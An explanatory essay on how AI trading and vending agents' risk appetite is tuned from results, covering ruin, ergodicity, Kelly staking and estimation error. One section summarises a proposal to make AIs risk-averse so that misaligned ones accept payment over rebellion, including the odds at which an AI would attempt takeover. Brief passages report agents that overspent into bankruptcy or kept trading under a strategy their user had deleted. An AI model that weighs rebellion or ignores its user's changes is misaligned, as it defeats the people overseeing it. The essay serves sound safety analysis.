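# Tuning an AI agent's appetite for risk from its results, and the danger of ruin

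## What is tuned, and what ruin means

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that acts on its own over many steps. It may place trades, restock a shop or spend a computing budget. Its risk appetite is how large and how variable a gamble it will accept. People who run such agents often adjust that appetite based on the results of earlier gambles. They then face a problem that gamblers and insurers have long known about, which is that a player who keeps changing bet sizes can go broke even when the odds are favourable.

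Many people can now do this. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that the brokerage opened trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers in late September 2026. Each agent gets a dedicated account, and the customer can limit how much it trades at a time.

### The loop

Suppose a trading agent has 100 units of money. This is its bankroll, the exhaustible resource it needs to keep acting. The agent puts 10 units on a trade that pays even money, so a win adds 10 and a loss takes 10. Its stake, the fraction of the bankroll at risk in one decision, is 10%. The trade wins, and a log records the gain. The tuner, which may be a person or software, decides that the agent can risk more and raises the stake to 15%. The agent wins again and now has 126.5 units. The tuner raises the stake to 20%, the third trade loses, and the bankroll drops to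 101.2.

With a constant stake of 10%, the same two wins and one loss would have left 108.9. Nobody acted rashly in this example, but a rule that raises the stake after gains will put the largest stake on whichever trade ends the winning run.

Trading agents are ordinarily designed to act, record, adjust and act again. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies and organises them around this cycle. In 80 of the studies, the agents issued tradable actions, which the researchers evaluated in a backtest, a simulation, a benchmark or a live market.

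### The vocabulary of a gamble

Suppose the trade in the example wins 55% of the time. Its expected value, the average gain over many repetitions, is 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1. Dividing this by the 10 units staked gives an edge of 0.10, the average gain per unit staked. Variance measures how widely the results scatter, and is the average squared distance from the expected value. Here the variance is 99.

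| Gamble, from a bankroll of 100 | Expected gain | Variance | Amount at risk | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 10 (55%) or lose 10 (45%) | 1 | 99 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Win 50 (55%) or lose 50 (45%) | 5 | 2,475 | 50 | 0.10 |
| Win 2 (99%) or lose 98 (1%) | 1 | 99 | 98 | about 0.01 |

Raising the stake from 10 to 50 multiplies the expected gain by five and the variance by twenty-five. The edge doesn't change, because the agent is no better at choosing trades.

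The gamble that wins 2 or loses 98 has the same expected gain and variance as the gamble that wins or loses 10, but a different skew, or lopsidedness of results. About six agents in ten would get through fifty such trades without a loss, and a tuner would see only small, steady gains in their records. Real trading records can have this shape. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) examined 6,400 closed positions from a fleet of language-model agents, most of them trading simulated money at live prices. Only 3.2% of the positions ended in liquidation, the forced closing of a position whose losses have used up its collateral, but these accounted for 74% of the gross loss.

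Drawdown is how far the bankroll has fallen from its highest point so far. In the three-trade example it is 25.3 units, or 20% of the peak of 126.5, even though the agent finished with slightly more than it started with.

Researchers can measure an agent's risk appetite by having it choose between small gambles and sure amounts. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a 50% chance of 20 tokens or a sure amount between 5 and 15. A risk-neutral agent switches to the sure amount when it reaches 10, the expected value of the gamble. A risk-averse agent switches at a lower amount, and a risk-seeking one at a higher amount. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched at about 7.6, while every size of the later GPT-5.6 switched within half a token of 10. Most of the leading 2026 models behaved similarly to GPT-5.6, though Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was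 more cautious.

Risk neutrality is a safe default when only a handful of tokens are at stake, but it is dangerous when an agent can stake its whole bankroll. Each unit staked on the 55% trade adds 0.10 to the expected value, so a strictly risk-neutral agent would stake all 100 units, and 45% of the time it would lose everything on its first decision. The token experiments don't establish whether a model would do this, because they used even odds throughout. Mikaelson and colleagues name rare, extreme outcomes as a case that needs separate study.

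### Ruin, with and without money

Ruin is a loss after which the agent cannot continue, so unlike other large losses, it cannot be made up by later gains. With money, the clearest example is an empty bankroll, but ruin usually happens somewhat above zero. An agent that always stakes half of what it has left will never reach zero, but six losses in a row will take it from 100 to less than 1.6. At that point, a minimum order size or a daily fee will prevent it from continuing.

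Averages can easily hide ruin. If many agents each stake everything on the 55% trade, their mean bankroll after one round is 110, but nearly half of them have lost everything. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) discusses this difference between the average over many runs and the experience of a single agent over time. The difference directly affects what an agent should maximise.

Anthropic included a condition for ruin in the prompt of an agent that ran a vending machine: "You go bankrupt if your money balance goes below $0". In a related trial at a newspaper's offices, Futurism reported, an agent that started with $1,000 ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and its spending ruined it. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a simulated version that lasts a year. Its headline score is the average final balance over five runs. Four runs that end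 at $5,000 and one that ends at nothing would score $4,000, the same as five runs that each end at $4,000. Someone choosing an agent to run one shop would want to know whether any of the runs had ended at nothing, which the average doesn't show.

Ruin need not involve money. A robot that takes a fast route down a staircase, with a 1% chance each time of a fall that wrecks it, has only about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred descents. A research agent that uses its whole monthly computing allowance on one experiment that is unlikely to succeed can run nothing more that month, whatever it has learned. An operator or regulator can also withdraw a deployment after a single incident.

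*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) calculates the risk that an agent will be withdrawn for taking a forbidden action. One agent in the model at first takes such an action about once in ten thousand occasions, and less often as it gains experience. A single copy has a 98.6% chance of avoiding any violation over 139 occasions. If a hundred copies are running and a violation by any one of them ends the deployment for all, the chance of survival falls to 25%. Among the policies the paper compares, only an outright prohibition removes the risk of a violation, but a mistaken prohibition can also be fatal if the situation requires the banned action.

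Non-financial ruin is harder to manage in one respect. A trader can halve the possible loss by halving the stake, but an event such as a withdrawal often can't be made smaller. The tuner can then only make it less likely or reduce the number of occasions on which it could happen. The loss may also fall on people other than the customer. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* points out that reckless agents expose their developers to legal, reputational and moral liability. The developer could lose the product over a gamble that loses one customer a modest sum.

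### Four places to make the change

The tuner can change an operator's setting, the text the model reads, the model's weights, or the choice of which agents to keep and copy.

A setting is the most direct of these. The agents that Barton and colleagues studied had a risk slider with five levels, and each step up added about 0.4 to the leverage the agent chose. Leverage is the size of a position relative to the money behind it, so at fivefold leverage a 1% price move changes that money by 5%. Users could also name a leverage in their written strategy, and the agents followed it closely. Market conditions and an agent's own recent profit or loss had no comparable effect on position size. Results therefore affected these agents' risk appetite mostly through users, who looked at the results and changed the configuration.

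An agent's results can change its appetite for risk without a person's involvement, through changes to its prompt or memory. *FinMem* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave a trading agent two written characters, one risk-seeking and one risk-averse, and a rule for switching between them when the cumulative return over a short period, such as three days, fell below zero. Other systems keep a diary of past trades and feed parts of it back to the model. In the tests of *LiveMACE* (2026), persistent memory reduced every model's extreme losses because the agents wrote themselves cautious rules, such as waiting for confirmation and not chasing a rising price. The same rules made them miss gains in steadily rising markets. Memory can also lead an agent to take more risk. *MemEvoBench* (2026) lists among its financial hazards an agent that recalls its successes more readily than its failures and grows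 overconfident in strategies that may have won by luck.

Text also gives imprecise control over an agent's appetite for risk. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that prompts shift a model's risk preference in a rough, qualitative way and that adding examples to the prompt gives unstable results. Deleted text can still affect an agent. One agent in the fleet of Barton and colleagues opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later.

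The weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its output, and reinforcement learning is the usual way to change them in response to results. The model produces an answer or an action, and a program or a second model scores it. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Unlike in simple fine-tuning, the model receives no correct answer to copy (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026).

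Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, trained a model in this way to rate shares on a five-step scale from strong sell to strong buy, with rewards based on market outcomes adjusted for volatility. Training a model's weights can apparently set its risk appetite very precisely. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small model towards a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.0045 and then measuring 0.00456 in its choices. The researchers chose that target in advance, but a tuner who works from results has to infer it. If the inferred target is wrong, precise training will still give the model that risk appetite.

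Selection can change how a population of agents behaves without changing any individual agent. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of twenty agents that solved arithmetic problems for pay. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. No agent had a memory, received feedback or knew the payment rule. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in 25 rounds. In a market that charged for the length of the output, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although nothing in the payment rule concerned accuracy. The experiment did not measure risk appetite, but any trait that affects which agents stay solvent can be selected in the same way. A record of only the survivors will then make the gambles they took look better than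 they were, a distortion known as survivorship bias.

An agent may also tune its own appetite for risk. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares populations that change only by selection, populations whose members also learn, and agents that generate variants of themselves and keep the best. The agents that generate their own variants adapt fastest when learning works well enough. But if the measure of success is wrong, trying more variants moves them towards the wrong behaviour faster, while their measured score keeps improving.

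### What a result contains

All of these methods draw on the same raw material, and it is poor material. For an even-money trade, the result breaks down as follows:

change in bankroll ÷ bankroll = stake × (edge + luck)

Two agents each win one bet. The first has an edge of 0.10 and stakes 10%, so it gains 10%, which in the formula is 0.10 × (0.10 + 0.90). The second has no edge and stakes 50%, so it gains 50%, or 0.50 × (0 + 1). Ranking them by profit puts the agent with no edge first, and anyone who copies that agent will copy its large stake.

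A good log will show the stake, though with a skewed gamble the amount truly at risk may still be hard to see. Each result combines the agent's edge and its luck in a single number, and it takes many trades to separate them. After a hundred even-money trades, an agent with no edge has about an 18% chance of winning 55 or more, and an agent with a true win rate of 55% has about an 18% chance of winning 50 or fewer. Xia and colleagues add that trading feedback is delayed and partly confounded, because profit appears only after execution and depends on positions built up over many earlier steps.

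In production, Barton and colleagues found that agents with byte-identical prompt templates ended about $3,500 apart. In one comparison, two agents differed only by a fifteen-minute shift in schedule, and one lost $88 while the other gained $21. An agent's rank in one period had almost no relation to its rank in the next, with a correlation of 0.018. Neither of their two fleets had any edge in predicting price direction. Promoting the top-ranked agents would therefore have selected for luck and for the size of the risks they took.

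The tuner should first choose what the agent should maximise and then how much it should stake, before deciding how to update its appetite for risk. The standard reference point for the stake is the Kelly stake, which makes a bankroll grow fastest when the odds are known. The tuner also has to decide how much chance of ruin to tolerate over the agent's whole run, and how far to lower the stakes when many copies could fail together. After that, the tuner can decide which agents to keep based on their results, and how far to change a single agent's appetite based on its own. The record of results may be missing large losses, so the tuner must judge how far to rely on it for both decisions. The tuner also has to decide which tests to run before real stakes are involved, which limits to enforce in operation, how those limits can be changed, and whether tuning on results is safe at all in a given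 setting.

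## Choosing what the agent should maximise

An agent that trades or bets can have the highest possible average profit, which seems the natural objective, and still be almost certain to lose nearly all its money. A simple coin game shows how this can happen.

### A coin game with a rising mean

An agent starts with a bankroll of 100 and stakes all of it on every toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to the bankroll and tails removes 40%, so the expected gain is 5% per toss. Two tosses have four equally likely results: 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, which equals two rounds of 5% growth, but only one of the four is above 100.

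One head and one tail, in either order, multiply the bankroll by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over a long run about half the tosses are heads, so the typical bankroll shrinks by 10% for every two tosses, or about 5% per toss.

| Tosses | Mean bankroll | Median bankroll | Runs that end above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110.25 | 90 | 25% |
| 20 | 265 | 35 | 25% |
| 100 | about 13,150 | about 0.5 | 14% |
| 1,000 | about 1.5 × 10²³ | practically zero | 0.01% |

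The mean grows because of a few extremely lucky runs. Over 100 tosses, more than half of the mean comes from runs with 71 or more heads, and only about one run in 60,000 has that many. A tuner who simulated a thousand runs would probably see no such run, so the simulated average would be well below 13,150.

The mean in the table is an ensemble average, the average over many agents or runs at one moment. A time average follows one agent through a long run of decisions. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* defines a reward process as ergodic if these two averages are equal. If r(i, t) is the reward that run i brings at step t, the condition is

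average of r(i, t) over infinitely many runs = average of r(i, t) over infinitely many steps

for any choice of step on the left and of run on the right, with probability one. A weaker version, asymptotic ergodicity, only requires the averages to agree once the process has had time to settle.

The coin game is not ergodic in either sense. The ensemble average gain is 5 on the first toss and 5.25 on the second, and keeps growing. In a single long run, the average gain per toss tends to zero because the agent soon has almost nothing left to win or lose. Ergodicity can also fail when the agent can enter a state it cannot leave, or when its environment keeps changing, for example because other agents are learning too.

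### Fixed sums and shares of the bankroll

In the coin game, each result changes the size of the next bet. Suppose instead that heads always pays 50 and tails always loses 40, and that the agent has enough credit to keep playing after early losses. After 100 tosses, its mean and median gains are both 500, and about 86% of runs end with a profit, compared with 14% when the agent stakes its whole bankroll on every toss.

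Price and Connaughton (2023), in *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles*, call gambles for fixed sums additive and gambles for a share of current wealth multiplicative. In an additive game, the long-run gain per round equals the expected gain, so an agent that maximises expected gain also does best over time. In a multiplicative game, the gains have no stable average because their size depends on all earlier results. Taking logarithms solves this by turning multiplication into addition. In the coin game, the natural logarithm of the bankroll rises by 0.405 on heads and falls by 0.511 on tails, whatever the bankroll is. The average of these two changes, −0.053, is the growth rate, which is the same for the ensemble as for a single long run.

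Many agents play a mixture of additive and multiplicative games. A vending agent that earns 50 cents on every can is playing an additive game while its shelves are full, but once it reinvests its earnings in more stock, its later profits depend on its earlier ones. A trading agent that sizes every position as a share of its account is playing a multiplicative game throughout. Its growth rate depends on that share, and even the coin game has a positive growth rate if the stake is small enough.

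### The argument for the time average

The physicist Ole Peters has built a research programme called ergodicity economics on this difference. In *The Ergodicity Problem In Economics*, Peters (2019) argues that economic theory assumes ergodicity where it does not hold. He traces the expected value back to letters between Pascal and Fermat, who were trying to work out what was fair, not to advise gamblers.

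In *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), Peters had already argued that anyone who uses an expected value must justify it. A time average describes something that happens to one person or system, but an expected value is an average over an ensemble, which needs a justification such as a large sample of real systems. Gamblers who agree to share their winnings would have one, and so might an operator who pools the accounts of many agents. Without such a justification, using the ensemble average amounts to assuming "an infinite number of parallel universes".

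Most economists handle risk with expected utility theory. It gives each amount of money a utility, a number for how much a person values having it, and the person picks the option with the highest average utility. A person is risk-averse if extra money adds less and less utility. With logarithmic utility, for example, going from 100 to 200 is worth as much as going from 200 to 400. Economists usually treat the shape of the utility function as a matter of taste, but Peters derives it from the game. An agent that maximises its growth rate behaves as if it had linear utility in an additive game and logarithmic utility in a multiplicative one. Two people with the same aim may therefore take different risks because their circumstances differ.

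Peters and Alexander Adamou extended this correspondence to other kinds of wealth process in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018). They also argue that a utility function does not in itself protect a gambler. In one of their gambles, expected utility rises by 5% per round, but any individual gambler's utility falls by about 5% per round in the long run.

### What the economists object to

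The economist Paul Samuelson objected to this kind of reasoning decades earlier, arguing that a long horizon does not require anyone to have logarithmic utility. He and Robert Merton wrote in 1974 that the law of large numbers had "tempted various writers" to replace a person's actual utility function with the logarithm. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, quotes the passage and uses a standard investment problem to show why the horizon need not matter.

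An investor divides money between a safe asset with return r and a risky asset with expected return μ and volatility σ. The investor's relative risk aversion is a constant, γ, and higher values mean more caution. The best share to put in the risky asset is

(μ − r) ÷ (γ × σ²)

This formula does not depend on how long the money stays invested. Maximising the growth rate gives the same formula with γ = 1. If the risky asset returns five percentage points more than the safe one, with a volatility of 20%, an investor maximising growth puts 125% of their wealth into it, borrowing the extra 25%. An investor with γ = 3 puts in 42%.

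The same is true of investors who are bolder than a growth-maximiser. Take an agent whose utility is its bankroll raised to the power 0.75, which makes it mildly risk-averse. One toss of the coin game at full stake raises its expected utility by 1.9%. The tosses are independent, so these increases compound, and the agent values 100 tosses from a bankroll of 100 as highly as a guaranteed 1,160. Its median final bankroll is still 0.5. The agent values the tosses this highly because it gives a lot of weight to unlikely fortunes, not because its arithmetic is wrong.

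In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, a reply to Peters in *Nature Physics*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) deny that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions and applies equally to a choice that one person makes only once. Any decision under uncertainty involves considering results that may never happen, and doing so doesn't require parallel universes.

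They also give an example in which the growth rate is a bad guide. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds of either process A or process B. Process A always divides wealth by 1,000. Process B multiplies wealth by 10, except for a one-in-10,000 chance each round that it multiplies wealth by 10 to the power −200,000. After three rounds, A leaves the person with less than a cent, while B leaves them with $10 million with a probability above 99.9%. But in powers of ten, the growth rate is −3 per round for A and about −19 for B, so a growth-maximiser would choose A.

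The ergodicity economists have an answer to this. *Menger 1934 revisited* already limits time averages to cases where the system has time to go through its typical range of results, and three rounds are far too few for an event that happens once in 10,000. But someone then has to judge whether the horizon is long enough, which is hard for an agent that may run for a month. Even in the coin game, one run in seven is still ahead after 100 tosses.

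The expected growth rate cannot rank the available options if every one of them carries some chance of emptying the bankroll. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any such chance, however small, makes the expected growth rate minus infinity. A tuner who maximises it therefore still needs a separate way to decide how much chance of ruin is acceptable.

Toda is harsher, calling ergodicity economics pseudoscience because it has produced few testable predictions. He challenges it with a simple life-cycle problem in which a person lives through youth, middle age and retirement, earns an income, and decides in each period how much to spend and invest. A doctoral student in economics could solve this numerically for a given utility function, but Toda sees no sign that growth-rate maximisation offers a solution. Ergodicity economists can reply that expected utility theory also has a gap. According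 to Price and Connaughton, it gives no reason for choosing one utility function over another, whereas the growth argument derives the function from the type of gamble.

Some experimental evidence also comes from people. Meder and colleagues gave participants about $150 and 312 rounds of fifty-fifty gambles, once with fixed sums and once with multiples of the money they had accumulated. People were more cautious with the multiples, as expected from the growth argument. Doctor and colleagues reply that the experimenters carried out only ten randomly selected choices and kept the final payment between zero and about $560. Compounding is also hard to judge, so participants may have been cautious because they were unsure of the odds.

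Whether people maximise growth matters little for what an AI agent should do, because the tuner is choosing an objective, not predicting one. Toda's life-cycle problem matters more, because the owner of a vending agent will want to take money out at some point, and the growth rate of the agent's account doesn't help the owner decide how much to take or when.

Despite their different language, the two sides agree on two mathematical results. Over enough multiplicative bets on the same terms, an agent with a higher growth rate will almost surely end up richer than one with a lower rate. Maximising growth in such a game also leads to the same choices as maximising expected logarithmic utility. The mathematics does not require an operator to adopt the growth rate as an objective. An operator who does so chooses to care about what will almost certainly happen and to give up the very small chance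 of a fortune, as most people with a single bankroll probably would.

### Kelly betting and expectation maximising

Commenters on a forum post, *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, had the same argument. In the post, Alice and Bob each have $100 and can bet at even money with a 60% chance of winning. Alice can spread her money over a hundred independent one-dollar tickets, so she will probably finish the round with about $120. Bob can buy only one ticket per round, at any price he likes. If he always stakes everything, his chance of having any money left after ten rounds is about 0.6%. The post recommends that he stake 20% of his money each round, the Kelly stake, which makes his money grow by about 2% per round.

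Several commenters disagreed. If Bob cares only about expected money, they said, he should stake everything every time, and he will have no reason to regret it when he goes broke. He prefers a tiny chance of an astronomical sum to a near-certainty of a moderate one, and the fact that his game is non-ergodic gives him no reason to change his mind. His strategy looks foolish because hardly anyone values money this way.

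A realistic limit on winnings can make both strategies wrong. In one version of the game, a player starts with $25, has 300 rounds at the same odds, and cannot keep more than $250. According to one commenter, a player who bets Kelly throughout, except when that would exceed the cap, finishes with $238.04 on average. The best strategy averages $246.61, and its first bet is about $2, compared with $5 for Kelly. Once the player is likely to reach the cap anyway, extra growth adds little, but going broke would still be a large loss. An agent with a fixed sales target or a limited market is in a similar position.

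Part of the dispute goes away if the agent maximises ordinary expected value over its whole run rather than one step at a time. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* gives the example of a delivery robot. A short route through a crowd earns 90 points per delivery, with a 1% chance on each trip of the robot being destroyed. A longer route earns 80 points and is safe. For a single trip, the short route has the higher average, about 89 points. But a destroyed robot also loses all its later deliveries, so the safe route has the higher expected total over 23 or more trips.

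In the coin game, however, staking everything gives the highest expected bankroll over any number of tosses. A longer planning horizon will not make an agent cautious in a game like this, so the tuner has to change the objective.

Someone also has to decide what counts as the bankroll. Another forum post, *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, considers an even-money bet with a 75% chance of winning. Under logarithmic utility, the best stake is half of one's wealth. A young professional who counts future earnings worth 20% of her current wealth should therefore stake 60% of what she has now. If her future earnings are worth more than her current wealth, she should stake everything she has now.

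The owner of an AI agent may be in the same situation. Suppose someone with $10,000 gives an agent $100 to trade with, and the agent finds an even-money trade that wins 55% of the time. The agent would stake $10 to maximise the growth of its own account. An owner with logarithmic utility over the whole $10,000 would stake $1,000, and so would want the agent to stake all of its $100. The right stake depends mainly on whether the owner would refill an empty account. If an empty account would end the deployment, the agent should treat the $100 as all it has.

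### Whose attitude to risk

When an agent handles other people's money, someone must also decide whose attitude to risk it should follow. Rethink Priorities contrasts two models. In the first, the agent is its user's proxy and should take the risks the user would take. In the second, it is an off-the-shelf tool for getting good results, and its developer sets its attitude to risk or lets users choose from several versions.

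The report illustrates the difference with a financial adviser who makes an extremely risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings, and the bet pays off. If the client was cautious only as a way of getting money, she has lost nothing. But if she minds having such risks taken with her savings, the adviser has deprived her of something she values, even though she is richer. Anyone tuning an agent from its results should take the second possibility seriously, because a log of profits would record the bet simply as a success.

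Most people are cautious. In lottery experiments by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, which Rethink Priorities cites, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition, and 13% to 29% were risk-neutral. An agent acting as a proxy for a typical user would therefore have to be more cautious than most of the leading 2026 models, which were close to risk-neutral in token tests by Mikaelson and colleagues.

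Making an agent a faithful proxy requires good data about the user, and Rethink Priorities doubts that such data are easy to get. People's choices in hypothetical lotteries are a poor guide to what they do with real money, and different methods of measuring risk aversion rank the same people differently. Attitudes to risk also vary between areas of life, so someone who arrives late at airports may be very careful with a pension. In one survey, self-reported attitudes in areas such as health, driving and finance correlated with each other at about 0.5.

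Inferring a user's risk preferences from their choices has limits too. Price and Connaughton simulated agents whose utility functions all came from one known family. Once the agents were wealthy enough, those with different risk preferences made the same choices, so an observer could no longer tell them apart. Human users' preferences are harder to infer, since nobody knows what family their utility functions belong to, or whether they have stable ones.

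Rethink Priorities therefore leans towards the off-the-shelf model. It suggests asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, sorting them into a few broad classes, and giving each class an agent with a matching risk profile. The agent could then adjust to its user within a single domain, without applying what it learns about flight bookings to investments. The report compares this approach to the portfolios that brokers offer. In one broker's table of hypothetical results from 1970 to 2014, a conservative portfolio turns $10,000 into about $390,000 with a maximum loss of 14%, and an aggressive one turns it into about $892,000 with a maximum loss of 44%. An ordinary investor can choose between these without knowing what a utility function is. The choice is limited, though, because no portfolio is made up entirely of shares.

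These doubts apply especially to tuning from results, because a run of profitable trades doesn't show how large a loss the user could bear. The user may well ask for more risk after such a run, but that request could reflect excitement about recent luck more than a lasting preference. A tuner who wants a proxy should ask about tolerance for losses before the results come in, and should be slow to revise the answer because of a good month.

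### The case for risk-averse AIs

Cautious agents may be desirable even when their users would accept more risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues that developers should train AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power, as protection in case the AIs turn out to have unintended goals.

The argument is about how much developers would have to offer such an AI to keep it cooperative. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing control of everything. If it is risk-neutral, they would have to offer it more than half of everything. They could hardly give away that much, and the AI would have little reason to believe the offer.

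A risk-averse AI would settle for much less. Forethought recommends the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how risk-averse it is. This utility can never exceed 1, so even the whole universe is worth only slightly more to the AI than a modest sum. With α = 0.01, an AI that sees a 51% chance of being paid and a 50% chance of successful rebellion would cooperate for about $394. Spread out as a wage, that is about ten cents a day. The exact level of risk aversion matters little, and an AI with an α 10,000 times smaller would still cooperate for about $3.9 million. Too high an α has a cost, however, because the AI would then prefer to steal a small sum with near-certainty over earning a larger one with less certainty.

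An agent that maximises its growth rate does not have this kind of risk aversion. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so a large enough prize can still tempt the agent. Suppose that a failed rebellion or a broken promise leaves an AI with $1, and that a successful rebellion brings it a quadrillion dollars. With the same odds as before, a 51% chance that the promise is kept and a 50% chance that the rebellion succeeds, an AI with logarithmic utility would cooperate only if it were promised about half a quadrillion dollars.

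On the 55% even-money trade, an agent with Forethought's utility function and α = 0.01 stakes about $10 whatever its wealth, while a growth-maximiser stakes $10 from a bankroll of $100 and $1,000 from a bankroll of $10,000. Forethought deliberately made the AI's choices independent of wealth so that it does not become bolder as it gets richer. This independence also means that the prospect of repeating a gamble many times does not change the AI's choices. If it would refuse each of a set of independent gambles, it would refuse the whole set, a result Forethought takes from Samuelson.

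An AI this cautious would be a poor trader if it treated a client's money the same way. Forethought's solution is to give the AI one attitude to risk for its own resources and another for other people's. Hedge-fund traders are mostly risk-averse about their own wealth, but their bonuses encourage them to be closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money. Developers could pay AIs under a similar scheme.

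Forethought accepts that the proposal may fail. An AI would still rebel, however risk-averse it was, if it were nearly certain of success. Developers cannot safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over, so they would have to rely on caution about small sums carrying over to enormous ones. In Forethought's initial experiments with language models, caution carried over substantially but imperfectly. Training for risk aversion might also bring out other traits, such as timidity, some of which could be harmful.

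This argument gives anyone tuning an agent on its results a reason to be careful about what the tuning rewards. A risk-neutral agent maximises average profit, so a training rule that rewards average profit will tend to push the model towards risk neutrality, whatever the tuner intended. If caution about small gambles can carry over to large ones, neutrality might too, although Forethought's experiments were about risk aversion. A tuner who wants bolder trading can raise the stake limit in the operator's settings, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Retraining the weights on profit could also change how the model treats gambles unrelated to the client's account.

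## Setting the stake: the Kelly rule and errors in the estimated edge

An operator who wants the highest growth rate can calculate the stake from the odds. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who hears baseball results over a private wire while he can still bet at the original odds. If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet everything. If it is sometimes wrong, betting everything each time will eventually leave him broke, so Kelly worked out what share of his money he should bet instead.

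### The calculation

Suppose a bet wins with probability p and pays b units for each unit staked, and a loss costs the whole stake. An agent that stakes a fraction f of its bankroll multiplies the bankroll by 1 + bf when it wins and by 1 − f when it loses. With natural logarithms, its growth rate per bet is

g(f) = p × log(1 + bf) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

A larger stake raises the first term and lowers the second. At the best stake, a tiny further increase adds as much to one as it takes from the other, so

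pb ÷ (1 + bf) = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − f)

Solving for f gives the Kelly stake:

f = p − (1 − p) ÷ b

The Kelly stake is the edge divided by b. For an even-money bet, b is 1, so the stake equals the edge, 2p − 1. If the edge is zero or negative, the agent should not bet.

An even-money bet that wins 60% of the time has an edge of 0.20, so the Kelly stake is 20% of the bankroll. The table shows what happens to a bankroll of 100 at this and other stakes.

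| Stake | Growth rate per bet | Median after 100 bets | Mean after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.009 | 240 | 270 |
| 10% | 0.015 | 450 | 724 |
| 20% | 0.020 | 749 | 5,050 |
| 30% | 0.015 | 437 | about 33,900 |
| 40% | −0.002 | 78 | about 220,000 |
| 50% | −0.034 | 3 | about 1.4 million |

At the Kelly stake, the typical bankroll doubles about every 34 bets. Its growth falls to zero at a stake of about 39%. The mean bankroll rises with each larger stake in the table, so a tuner who looked only at average results would keep raising the stake.

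Kelly also showed that the best growth rate, measured in doublings per bet, equals the amount of information the wire carries, measured in bits. A tip that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.029 bits, so no fixed stake can give the gambler a long-run growth rate above about 0.029 doublings per bet. Raising a poorly informed agent's stake therefore can't push its long-run growth rate past the limit set by its information.

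### Staking too much

For even-money bets with a small edge, the growth rate is roughly

g(f) ≈ f × edge − f² ÷ 2

The gain from betting rises in proportion to the stake, but the growth lost to swings rises with the square of the stake. Growth therefore reaches zero at about twice the Kelly stake. Staking half or one and a half times the Kelly amount keeps about three-quarters of the maximum growth, as the 10% and 30% rows show, but the larger stake has three times the volatility. Someone who cares about growth has no reason to stake more than Kelly, because a smaller stake would give the same growth with smaller swings.

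The same method works for the coin game in which heads adds 50% to the amount staked and tails removes 40%. A stake of f multiplies the bankroll by 1 + 0.5f or 1 − 0.4f with equal probability, and the growth rate is highest when

0.5 ÷ (1 + 0.5f) = 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.4f)

which gives f = 0.25. At that stake, one head and one tail multiply the bankroll by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, or growth of about 0.6% per toss. At a stake of one half they multiply it by 1.25 × 0.8, which is exactly 1, so the typical bankroll goes nowhere. Above one half it shrinks, as it did at full stake.

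A loss in this game takes only 40% of the stake, so staking a quarter of the bankroll risks 10% of it. Tepelyan and Lam (2026) point out in *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* that such a bet is equivalent to an ordinary bet plus some cash. Here the ordinary bet risks 10% of the bankroll to win 12.5%, and the Kelly formula with b = 1.25 and p = 0.5 also gives 10%.

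Tepelyan and Lam also give a common shortcut for small edges, where the Kelly stake is close to the expected return divided by its variance. This works well for the trade that wins or loses 10 from a bankroll of 100 and wins 55% of the time. It fails for the gamble that wins 2 with 99% probability and loses 98 otherwise, although the expected gain and variance are the same. If an agent repeats each gamble in proportion to its bankroll, the bankroll grows by 0.5% per bet with the first and shrinks by about 2% with the second. The agent should take the second gamble at only about half size, winning 1 or losing 50. A tuner whose agent may have a skewed payoff should use the full formula, including the worst possible loss.

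### The cost of a wrong estimate

An agent rarely knows its true chance of winning. Suppose it believes that it wins 70% of its even-money bets when the truth is 60%. Under the Kelly rule, it will stake 40% of its bankroll and expect growth of about 8% per bet, but the bankroll will slowly shrink. It will still win six in every ten bets, so a tuner who checks only the win rate will think the agent is doing well.

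Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, derive a simple rule for the cost of such errors. In terms of the edge, an agent that stakes its estimated edge on even-money bets grows at a rate of about

(edge² − error²) ÷ 2

where the error is the difference between the estimated and the true edge. An error half as large as the edge costs a quarter of the growth. An error as large as the edge removes all of it, as in the example, where the true edge is 0.20 and the agent believes it is 0.40.

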